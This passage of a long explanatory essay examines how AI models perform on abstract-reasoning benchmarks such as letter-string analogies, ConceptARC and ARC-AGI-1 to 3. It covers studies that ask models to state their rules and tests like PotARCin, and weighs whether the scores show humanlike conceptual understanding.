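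Even so, a fall shows that the score on the familiar version overstated the general ability. GPT-4o scored 85% with the ordinary alphabet but 48% with symbols, while the children's 62% is a much better guide to how they would do elsewhere. This matters to anyone deciding whether to trust a system with unfamiliar cases, whatever caused the fall.

GPT-4o's 48% on a list of symbols it had not seen used as an alphabet must come from some ability to use the new order, because a solver who writes out an answer has almost no chance of guessing it. The drop in scores therefore does not show that the remaining correct answers were recalled. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the drop in Lewis and Mitchell's results to trouble with several things, among them retrieving a suitable comparison, abstracting from it and recasting the problem in a new form. Scores alone cannot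 distinguish between these difficulties. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (August 2026) uses Webb and colleagues' matrices to argue that researchers need to state a hypothesis about how a model's answers relate to human reasoning before they can treat a match in scores as evidence. One way to test such a hypothesis is to look inside the model for the relations that make up the puzzle. The September work on small models does this for letter strings. The researchers took internal activity from a forward-step puzzle, put it into a backward-step puzzle with the same starting letters, and measured how the predicted letters shifted.

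Mitchell's stronger claim, that models do not understand as people do, also depends on the failures persisting as models improve. Nobody seems to have checked whether they do for letter strings.

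## ConceptARC and the grid puzzles: does a correct answer show a grasp of the concept?

Grid puzzles have a much longer record than letter strings. By December 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all publishing their models' scores on these puzzles, according to ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a yearly contest on them. Mitchell's group has worked with the puzzles since 2023, when the best models did badly on them, so they are unusually useful for seeing which of her claims still hold now that models have improved.

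The computer scientist François Chollet introduced the puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He made 1,000 of them by hand. Each puzzle typically has two to four pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in every square of the answer rather than choosing from a list of options.

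Chollet wanted the puzzles to need very little knowledge. He relied on a hypothesis from developmental psychology that people are born with, or learn very early, a few systems of "core knowledge". The puzzles require three of them: knowledge of objects that persist and affect one another on contact, of small quantities that can be counted and compared, and of lines, shapes, symmetries, insides and outsides. He deliberately left out language, so a model's training text should help it much less than on a written exam.

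### A puzzle about sameness

In one puzzle from *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023), a grey line divides each grid in half. The example below applies the same rule to smaller, made-up grids. R is a red square, B is a blue square, a dot is an empty black square and the bar is the grey line.

```
Example 1     R . | R .     becomes     R . | R .
              . B | . B                 . B | . B

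Example 2     R R | R .     becomes     R R
              . . | . .                 . .

Example 3     . B | B B     becomes     . B
              . . | . R                 . .

New grid      B . | . B     becomes     ?
              . R | R .
```

The rule is to keep both halves if they are identical and only the left half if they differ. The halves of the new grid differ, so the answer is the left half, with blue at the top left and red at the bottom right.

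The three examples also fit another rule, which is to keep both halves whenever they have the same number of coloured squares. A solver using this rule would get the new grid wrong, because its halves differ but each has two coloured squares. It would be right on any new grid whose halves were identical or had different numbers of coloured squares, so those answers alone would not show whether the solver had the idea of sameness.

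Moskvichev and colleagues' main complaint about ARC was that its puzzles were not arranged by concept, so a correct answer to a puzzle about "greater than" did not show that the solver could use the concept anywhere else. They also thought ARC might be too hard, because many of its puzzles are difficult for people and a very hard test can hide progress by machines.

### Sixteen concepts, ten puzzles each

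Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC around 16 concepts, such as Copy, Inside and Outside, and Extend To Boundary, and made ten new puzzles for each. Every puzzle has three new grids to complete, which makes 480 in all. In one Sameness puzzle the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape, and in another only the lines that run in the same direction. Counting squares would not solve either. They made the puzzles by hand because they did not believe a program could invent interesting variations on a concept unless it already understood the concept. Mitchell and Odouard had earlier used the same approach on programs that beat people at a set of matrix puzzles, and found evidence that the programs had not learned general concepts.

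The researchers recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific. Most participants got one new grid from each of 17 puzzles, and almost every grid received attempts from at least eight people. Three of each person's puzzles were extremely simple and served as attention checks. The researchers dropped 12 people who failed two or more checks and 55 who gave no explanation of their solutions or wrote only phrases like "Nice", which left 415.

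The machines were GPT-4 and the two best programs from a 2020 ARC contest on the competition website Kaggle. The winner had solved 21% of the contest's 100 hidden puzzles and the runner-up 19%. The winning program had 142 hand-coded grid operations, such as rotating the grid or picking out the object with the most coloured squares. It searched for a sequence of these that turned every example input into the matching output. GPT-4 received the grids as rows of numbers, one number for each colour. People and machines each had three guesses per grid.

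The table gives accuracy on eight of the concepts. The last column comes from a later experiment in which GPT-4 received fuller instructions.

| Concept | People | 2020 Kaggle winner | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, fuller prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 97% | 50% | 20% | 43% |
| Top and Bottom 2D | 95% | 60% | 23% | 60% |
| Copy | 94% | 23% | 23% | 37% |
| Center | 94% | 50% | 33% | 37% |
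| Extend To Boundary | 93% | 77% | 7% | 20% |
| Same and Different | 88% | 53% | 17% | 23% |
| Extract Objects | 86% | 43% | 3% | 13% |
| Order | 83% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| All 16 concepts | 91% | 52% | 19% | 33% |

People scored between 83% and 97% on every concept. The Kaggle winner ranged from 23% to 77%, the runner-up from 3% to 57%, and GPT-4 with the short prompt from 3% to 33%.

The Kaggle winner scored 52% overall, but it was fairly good at extending a line to the edge of the grid and poor at copying an object, two tasks that people found about equally easy. A single score would have hidden this difference. The program's author had probably written operations that happened to suit one task and not the other. If a system does well on all ten versions of a concept, a shortcut is an unlikely explanation, since it would have to work for shapes, lines and halves of a grid.

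Low scores are harder to interpret because a solver that grasps the concept must still read the grid, keep track of positions and get every square right. GPT-4 also received each grid one row at a time, so two squares that touch vertically were some distance apart in its input. Its 7% on Extend To Boundary could mean that it lacked the concept of extending a line, or that it had the concept but lost track of the columns. Moskvichev and colleagues concluded from the low accuracies that the programs had failed "to develop the abstractions that ARC is meant to test", but GPT-4's scores alone do not support a conclusion that strong.

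The mistakes are more informative, at least about people. Some were careless, such as an answer grid one row too large, and some people gave up and left the grid blank or copied the input grid. Many others were near misses. In one Copy puzzle, a person correctly copied a green and red object into a blue rectangle but then deleted the original. In an Extend To Boundary puzzle, someone extended the line to the edge but filled in the object it came from. Both people evidently understood the concept but made a mistake in applying it. On the same grids, the Kaggle winner's answers showed no sign of copying or extending anything. GPT-4's errors were also hard to classify. Moskvichev and colleagues looked at only a sample of people's errors and gave no counts, so their observations don't establish how common each kind of mistake was.

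The exclusions favoured people somewhat, because the researchers removed the least attentive humans but no machines. Even if all 67 excluded people had got everything wrong, though, the human average would have fallen only from 91% to roughly 78%, still far above the machines. Moskvichev and colleagues admit some other weaknesses. Typically only eight to 14 people attempted each grid. A few puzzles have more than one reasonable answer, and in a few others the right answer is just a copy of the new grid, which a program might give by default.

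### Better instructions, and pictures instead of numbers

Mitchell's group tested two obvious objections to the GPT-4 result within months. The prompt had included very little about the task, and people had seen pictures while GPT-4 was given rows of numbers. In *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) addressed the first objection by giving GPT-4 detailed instructions and one solved example, and by asking again after a wrong answer, up to three guesses.

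GPT-4's overall accuracy rose to 33% with the new prompt, from 19% with the short one (25% on a setting that makes the model's answers more random). On Top and Bottom 2D it rose from 23% to 60%. The concept was the same, and so was the model in name, though the version may have differed, so much of the first failure on those puzzles seems to have come from inadequate instructions. Mitchell later urged her field to make this distinction between performance and competence. The new score was still 58 points below people's, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 lacked the basic abstract reasoning that the puzzles test. Since one change of prompt had nearly doubled the score, it would have been safer to conclude that nobody had yet got such reasoning out of GPT-4. They do allow that other prompts or formats might do better.

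To test the objection about pictures, Mitchell and her colleagues used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Running it on every puzzle would have cost too much, so they used only the 48 simple puzzles that had served as attention checks. The 482 original recruits, including those later excluded, had averaged 95% on these. GPT-4 scored 69% when given the puzzles as text, and GPT-4V scored 23% when given them as images. Without the solved example, GPT-4V scored 25%.

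Pictures therefore did not help. But the experiment is weak evidence about abstraction, because GPT-4V may have failed to read the grids rather than to reason about them. It could not consistently turn an image of a grid into text, and it solved nothing in preliminary trials unless each grid came as a separate image. The researchers had to accept a description of the answer grid in words, and they scored only that description, whether or not GPT-4V had found the right rule. Its results were also inconsistent. It solved 11 puzzles with the solved example and 12 without, but only seven were the same.

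In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 did much worse than people at these puzzles in every format that Mitchell's group tried. The experiments did not settle whether GPT-4 lacked the concepts or had them and could not apply them to a grid.

### o3 and the end of the first ARC

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize and renamed the benchmark ARC-AGI (the original set is now ARC-AGI-1). They offered $600,000 for an open-source program that could solve 85% of a private test set within 12 hours without internet access. Researchers had estimated average human accuracy at about 85%. The best result that year was about 55%, from programs that all used language models in some way.

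Then, on 20 December, OpenAI announced o3, one of the first reasoning models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives o3's results on 100 "semi-private" puzzles, which the organisers don't publish but do send to companies' servers. o3 attempted each puzzle several times, and its most common answer counted as final.

| Attempts per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle | Time per puzzle |
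|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

The costs are ARC Prize's estimates, which it revised after later price lists were published. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle. GPT-4o, released in the same year, had scored 5%. The human figure of 85% came from ARC's training puzzles, which Chollet had meant to be fairly easy, so the comparison with people if anything put o3 at a disadvantage.

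Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" but said that o3 was not AGI, since it still failed on some puzzles that people find very easy. He also reported that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75% of ARC's public training puzzles, and nobody had tested a version without that training. OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public in April 2025.

Mitchell responded within days in her newsletter post *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024). She called o3's performance "quite amazing" and the jump over earlier systems huge. She also partly retracted a remark she had made on Bluesky, a social network, that solving the puzzles by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. A brute-force program tries everything, but o3's language model steered the search towards plausible answers, which she thought was closer to what computer scientists call heuristic search.

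Her remaining objection was that the successful systems broke the three assumptions that had made ARC appealing to her: a solver should need hardly any practice on this kind of puzzle, should need only the few examples given, and should not use enormous amounts of computation. The 2024 contest winners broke all three, because they trained on large numbers of extra puzzles made by altering the originals, trained again on altered copies of the examples in each new puzzle, and generated many candidate answers. o3 certainly broke the assumption about computation, and perhaps the one about practice.

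Practice on hundreds of similar puzzles may teach a solver which rules puzzle-makers like, just as past papers can teach a student what examiners tend to ask. That is a narrower ability than finding a rule in something new. The amount of computation is a weaker objection. Needing 1,024 attempts does suggest that many individual attempts went wrong, but o3 still scored 75.7% at the lower setting, with six attempts.

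Mitchell was most interested in whether o3 had solved the puzzles by abstraction. She described a neural network that DeepMind had trained to play Breakout, a video game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. The network got very high scores, but it did much worse when other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned which action went with which arrangement of pixels, without learning the concept of a paddle that could be in different places. She did not claim that o3 worked this way, only that its ARC score was not enough to rule it out.

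So she asked for further tests:

- Variants of a puzzle that the system has already solved.
- Different puzzles on the same concept, as in ConceptARC.
- The same concepts in settings other than coloured grids.
- Studies of how the system works internally, and of how well it can explain its own reasoning.

Mitchell wanted the benchmark to have a private test set of more than 100 puzzles, and either strict limits on running time and cost or separate competitions for different amounts of computation. She also mentioned Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

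These requests were fair, and specific enough that someone could meet them and prove Mitchell wrong. She also admitted that outsiders did not know how o3 worked, and she did not choose between two possible explanations. Chollet guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning and used another model to judge them, while Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought it might be a single language model producing one word after another.

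### New versions and new scores

Chollet had expected that ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format with harder puzzles, might reduce o3's score to under 30%. The best program in the ARC-AGI-2 contest in 2025 solved 24% of the private set. By December 2025 the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had scored 37.6%, and a system that the company Poetiq built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 54%, according to ARC Prize.

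ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of small games with no instructions. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People with no training solved all 135 of them, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with a person, and the result is squared:

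score for a level = (human actions ÷ AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A system that takes 100 actions to solve a level that a person solves in ten scores 1% on that level. The human action count at launch came from the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary player would not score 100% either. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

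At launch every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The launch materials also included a small experiment much like the Breakout one. Using software that people had written for a particular game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. In May the best OpenAI model still scored only 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose very quickly.

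| Date (2024–2026) | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | | | 0.43% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | | 95.0% (OpenAI's figure) | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

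The last row comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a running table that goes up to 20 November 2026. The table also lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, so more than one company has now done this.

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that determines what input the model gets and what it can keep between moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write down, and its best score was 62.7%. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long histories, and Astra's best score there was 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recommends the Standard figure for comparing companies' models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives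 only the higher figure when it claims that the model "saturates" the test.

The Provider Adapter score is the better guide to whether Astra can work out the games. A person playing a game remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, and it seems odd to deny the machine that memory. The extra settings also weren't built for the test. Under the rule Chollet set out in July, when OpenAI complained about an earlier score, companies may use general settings available to all their customers but not a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

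ARC Prize had predicted that people would still need fewer actions than machines even after machines could finish the games, but with the Provider Adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. The notes it wrote in the Standard harness recorded where objects were, what the controls did and what to do next, in a compact algebraic shorthand that it made up. That looks a good deal more like a model of the game than like the Breakout network's learned responses to pixels. However, this description of the notes comes from ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and chose which notes to publish.

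### Which of the 2023 claims have lasted

Moskvichev and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no AI system was close to human accuracy and generalisation on ARC. By the end of 2024, o3 had made the claim about accuracy out of date. Mitchell and colleagues wrote later in 2023 that a large gap in basic abstract reasoning remained between people and the best AI systems. That claim is now out of date too, at least as far as these puzzles can measure the gap. ARC-AGI-2 was harder than the puzzles they had in mind, and models' scores on it rose from 37.6% to 90.4% in less than eight months.

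In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues doubted that searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, however many, would ever get near human performance. That forecast has held up. Chollet puts the limit of simple enumeration at about 50% on the original ARC, and the systems that did much better used language models.

The complaint about computation is much weaker than it was. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $2.20 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2025, a year after o3 had cost thousands of dollars on an easier test. The $2.20 was less than the $5 ARC Prize had paid people, although Opus 4.5 got most of the puzzles wrong. The price of a query is also only a rough measure of the resources used, and it leaves out training.

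Practice on the tests is a more serious problem now than it was with o3. Companies know what the ARC formats look like and have good reason to train for them. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, in The Decoder, reports a check on this by Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of interactive puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 improved enormously over its predecessor on ARC-AGI-3 but much less on Witness. In a Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this fits training on puzzles of the same genre, though his test cannot show what Anthropic did.

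There is a similar pattern among smaller models in ARC Prize's table. Inkling 2 Small, which the company Thinking Machines released in November, has 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The games assume the same kind of core knowledge as the grids. The squared scoring makes the last number look worse than it is, and exploring a game takes skills that completing a grid does not. Even so, anyone who had taken the first two scores as proof of a general grasp of objects and shapes would have expected far more on the third. For a model of this kind Mitchell's 2024 question is plainly the right one. For Astra and its successors, which do well in all three formats, her doubt is much harder to maintain on the scores alone, and someone would have to find simple variants at which they fail. (Whether success on all three has anything to do with AGI is a separate argument. ARC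 Prize itself does not claim that Astra is AGI.)

In 2023, Moskvichev and colleagues in Mitchell's group wrote that good performance on a wide range of variations would be "strong evidence that the system has understood the concept". That standard depends only on whether the answers are right. In *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, Beger, Fu and colleagues asked o3 for its rules on ConceptARC puzzles as well as its answers. On a puzzle about top and bottom, o3 produced a correct grid, but its rule did not mention top or bottom and failed on two of the puzzle's own examples.

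## Asking models to state the rule behind the answer

A model can produce a correct grid by using the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, or by using another rule that happens to fit, as counting squares sometimes would in the sameness puzzle. Because models normally receive the colours as digits, they may also use a pattern in the digits that would mean nothing in a picture. ARC's scoring gives full marks in all three cases.

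Mitchell's group tried to distinguish performance from competence by asking models to state the rule in words along with the finished grid. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave all 480 ConceptARC grids to three reasoning models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The models got the puzzles as text and as images, with and without permission to run Python code, and had one attempt each time.

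The group posted the paper in October 2025 as "Do AI models perform human-like abstract reasoning across modalities?", and Mitchell presented the question to her newsletter's readers on 6 October. That title was about what the models can do, while the new one, for NeurIPS 2026, is about how to test them. Performance is what a solver does on a test, and competence is the general ability that the test should reveal. The three main models are the same as in the 2025 version. A small extra experiment on GPT-5.2 must have been added later, because OpenAI released that model in December 2025.

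### Grading the rules

The group sorted the rules into three classes. A "correct-intended" rule works on the puzzle's examples and uses the concept that the designers wanted to test. A "correct-unintended" rule also works on the examples but does not use that concept. An "incorrect" rule fails on the examples. One member of the group graded each rule by comparing it with the designers' statement of the intended rule, a second member reviewed the grade, and the group discussed doubtful cases until they agreed.

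To see how much this depended on the grader, four members separately graded the same 192 rules. Any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Graders who assigned classes at random would also agree sometimes, so Beger and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The graders' average kappa was 0.70, which implies a chance agreement of about 49%. This level of reliability is good enough for comparing large shares, but a second grader would have disagreed about roughly one rule in seven, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The paper does not mention hiding from the graders whether a rule came from a person or a model, and the wording would often have revealed the source.

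### The second-smallest colour

In one puzzle the input is a single row of coloured squares, and the answer is the colour in the middle. One person wrote, "Select the colour that is in the middle of the input." o3 gave the same rule in programming terms, which was to take the element halfway along the list. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them in ascending order and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one.

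The rows below are made up, but they show how both rules can fit.

| Row | Colour in the middle | Claude's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 3 6 8 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 2 9 | 2 | 5 |

A model given the first two rows as examples and the third as its test would answer correctly with either rule, but the rules give different answers on the fourth row. In ARC's code 2 is red, 5 is grey and 9 is brown, so the row is grey, red, brown and the correct answer is red. Claude's rule gives grey. That rule makes no sense for someone looking at the picture, because colours, unlike their code numbers, are not smaller or larger than one another.

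On the real puzzle, Claude's rule fitted the examples and produced the right grid. Gemini gave a very similar rule and also got the grid right. The graders classified both rules as unintended.

Other unintended rules did not involve digits. In a puzzle about stacked shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle. This worked on the examples because lower shapes tend to be partly hidden, but it would fail if a higher shape were thin. In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a solver using the wrong rule would be right about half the time.

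### How often the rules missed the concept

In the main comparison, the models receive text input and use a medium amount of reasoning and Python. The human answers are unpublished data from the original ConceptARC experiment, in which participants saw pictures. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts, so human accuracy is 73%, compared with 91% when participants had three guesses.

| | Right grid | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | No clear rule |
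|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns are percentages of the correct grids only. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. This is the study's best-known result, and it needs two qualifications.

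The graders could not classify the rule for 18.8% of people's right answers, often because the person had written nothing useful. Leaving those answers out raises people's share of loose rules from 7% to 9%. If all of them had come from loose rules, the share would be 26%, the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since someone who writes a lazy explanation may still have understood the puzzle, but much of the range in between is consistent with the data.

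The 2023 experimenters also did not collect rules from people who got the grid wrong. The study therefore supports the claim that people who get a grid right have usually found the intended idea, but it gives less evidence of how often people find the idea at all. Over all 480 grids, o3 stated the intended rule about 57% of the time. People did so at least 54% of the time, and about 67% if the unclassified rules resembled the others. Some people with wrong grids had surely found the intended rule as well, so people were probably ahead by ten points or more, a smaller lead than the comparison of 27% with 7% suggests.

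### Why text flatters and images punish

The group also found that results differed between text and images. The next table compares the share of all puzzles where models produced the right grid with the share where they stated the intended rule, whether or not the grid was right. Beger and colleagues report the image figures, and the text figures are calculated from their published shares.

| With Python | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
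|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

In the text condition, o3's accuracy was 18 points higher than its rate of correct rules, and Gemini's was 14 points higher. Claude's two rates were about the same, but only because two kinds of error roughly cancelled out. It got some grids right for the wrong reason and slightly more wrong despite stating the right rule. Claude and o3 therefore tied on rules, although o3 was 20 points ahead on grids. Formatting also lowered Claude's accuracy. In the text condition without Python, it scored 60.2%, or 72.5% counting correct grids in a format the prompt had not asked for.

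With images, every model stated the intended rule more often than it produced the right grid. The models mainly had trouble reading the images. They got grid dimensions wrong, placed objects a square away from where they belonged, or gave colours the wrong digit. The group found such errors in 49% of o3's image answers, 60% of Claude's and 77% of Gemini's. Without Python, o3 got only 5.6% of the image puzzles right, and more reasoning did not help. With Python it got 29.2%, probably because it could use image-processing software to read the squares.

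Asking for the rule helps separate errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning, which the group's 2023 experiment on GPT-4V could not do. But misreading the image also makes the rule harder to find, as o3's drop from 57% to 40% shows, so even the rule scores on images may understate the models' reasoning ability.

Writing out the answer has its own difficulty. When the puzzles were given as text, o3 did better than people on Count (80% against 61%) and far worse on Clean Up (47% against 89%). The answer to a counting puzzle is often one short row, while Clean Up requires removing the stray squares and copying the rest of the grid without error.

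### Digits and symbols

If models rely on the digits, replacing them should make the models do worse. In the added experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 9 with symbols such as ! and &. They gave GPT-5.2 each public evaluation puzzle from the first two ARC sets twice.

| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

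They conclude that GPT-5.2 is fitted too closely to the usual notation and may be using shortcuts like the second-smallest colour. The claim about shortcuts does not follow from the scores, because a model that has practised thousands of puzzles written in digits could do worse with any other notation while still looking for shapes and symmetries. The group calls the test preliminary. It covers one model and one set of symbols, and the model kept most of its score on ARC-AGI-1, which fell by about 14 points.

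### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

A model might produce its grid one way and then make up a plausible rule afterward. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule described the grid that came with it, and it did more than 90% of the time in every condition (98% for o3 in text). The rules were therefore generally related to the answers, but this doesn't show that the models used them to produce the grids. Researchers dispute more broadly whether models' written reasoning reflects their actual process.

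Still, the likely direction of the error supports the group's conclusion. A model inventing an explanation after the fact would presumably choose a natural one, and "the colour in the middle" is far more natural than a procedure for sorting the rarest values. The odd rules are therefore more believable, and any invented rules are more likely to be among those the graders marked as intended.

The rules also changed from one attempt to the next. The group ran each model three times on 48 of the grids, in text and without Python. The overall shares hardly changed between runs, but the rule received the same grade all three times on only 54% to 56% of the grids. Some of this variation comes from inconsistent grading, but much of it must come from the models, so one attempt does not reveal *the* rule a model has for a puzzle. Across all its attempts in text, o3 stated the intended rule at least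 once for 86% of the grids, so it could often find the intended concept on puzzles where it used something else in other attempts.

### Who decides what was intended?

People's rules are also imprecise. "Remove the top object and the bottom object," for example, doesn't specify what counts as an object or what to do about a tie. A grader has to supply these details, and human graders do so without noticing because they would have made the same choices themselves. They don't do this for a rule stated in terms of cells and values.

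It can be hard to judge whether a rule is the intended one. In an Inside and Outside puzzle, Gemini's rule was to erase any magenta square that touches a black area connected to the border of the grid. The graders marked it as unintended because it works with neighbouring squares instead of objects and containers. They had some reason to, since the rule would fail on a solid magenta block three squares wide and three high, whose central square touches no black. But "connected to the border" is close to a definition of being outside, and a mathematician might still say that Gemini understood "outside" but was careless about "object".

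Beger and colleagues accept some of this. They regard unintended rules as a mismatch with the abstractions people use, not as mistakes, and they admit that the grading took judgement. They also counted words, and found that people's rules were more likely to contain words such as "object", "shape" and "line", while models' rules were more likely to contain "cell", "row" and "value". That is weak evidence about concepts, because the people were given coloured pictures and the models were given rows of digits.

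An obvious objection is that people working from digits might take the same shortcuts. Beger and colleagues write that nobody has tested this. They say they are instead disputing the claim, made by others, that high scores on the digit version show that models reason with humanlike abstractions. Their argument is sound, since a correct grid does not guarantee that the model used the intended idea. But it does not justify the comparison with people, which requires people and models to have seen the same thing. Giving volunteers the digits would be an inexpensive way to test the objection.

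A harsher complaint is that sceptics treat every success as a false positive and then look for a test that the model fails. The image results answer this well, because the same method showed there that the models had grasped more than their scores implied. The group has also published its data, including the grades, so anyone who doubts a grade can check it.

### PotARCin: five uses of one rule

PotARCin, by three of the same researchers (Beger, Yi and Mitchell), avoids human grading. The name combines ARC with "Potemkin understanding", which Marina Mancoridis and colleagues used to describe models that answer a benchmark's questions about a concept but fail closely related ones that a person who understood the concept would get right. Beger and colleagues therefore ask a model to use a puzzle's rule in five ways, all of which a computer can check.

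Suppose each row of a small grid has one grey square, and the answer colours the whole row red if the grey square is on the left, yellow if it is in the middle and green if it is on the right. The five tests would be:

- Definition: write a Python program that applies the rule to any grid of this kind.
- Classification: judge five pairs of grids, some of them faulty, such as one where a grey square on the left leads to a green row. A single misjudgement fails the test.
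- Constrained generation: make up a new pair that follows the rule.
- Editing: repair a faulty pair while staying close to it.
- Inversion: given an answer with rows of red, red and yellow, supply a grid that leads to it.

They tried five newer models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on P-ARC, a set of 50 new puzzles they made by hand. Most ran on a low reasoning setting.

| | ARC-AGI-1: new grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five uses | P-ARC: new grid | P-ARC: all five uses |
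|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Scores on ordinary ARC-AGI-1 grids did not reliably predict scores on the five uses. Gemini and Claude scored nearly the same on the ordinary grids but 20 points apart on the five uses, where Kimi, the weakest on the ordinary grids, matched Claude.

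Some of the drop is expected, though, because passing five tests is harder than passing one. A solver with an independent 85% chance on each test would pass all five only 44% of the time. The models did better than they would if their results on the five tests were independent, because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in every form. GPT-5.4 passed all five 46.6% of the time, compared with the 34% expected under independence.

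Beger and colleagues therefore ran a fairer comparison using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. Trying each of the five tests once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and trying a single test five times did so in 20.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but according to a footnote it almost disappears without constrained generation (15.0% against 14.4%). So most of the failures seem to be ordinary unreliability, which any test would reveal if repeated often enough. GPT-5.4 was also unreliable between whole runs, passing 185 puzzles in one and 188 in the other, but only 146 in both.

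The group also claims that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". It looked at cases in which a model had written a correct program but given a wrong answer on another test, and found that the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. This figure is almost bound to be low, because a correct program will hardly ever agree with a wrong answer. It is more useful to know how often models went wrong after writing a correct program, and the paper's counts imply that they did so in a minority of cases. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-5.4 judged 97% of the pairs correctly, and MiniMax, the weakest, 83%. Depending on the model, 78% to 93% of the new pairs they made up were valid.

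No people took the five tests. Beger and colleagues expect that someone who has really learned a rule could repair a broken example of it. That seems right, but many people cannot write a Python program, and most would occasionally misjudge a pair. For P-ARC, the team showed each puzzle to a few colleagues and kept it if at least one of them solved it. The results of 1% to 8% therefore have no human score for comparison. PotARCin shows that the models' grasp of a rule is less reliable than their grid scores suggest, but not whether it is less reliable than a person's.

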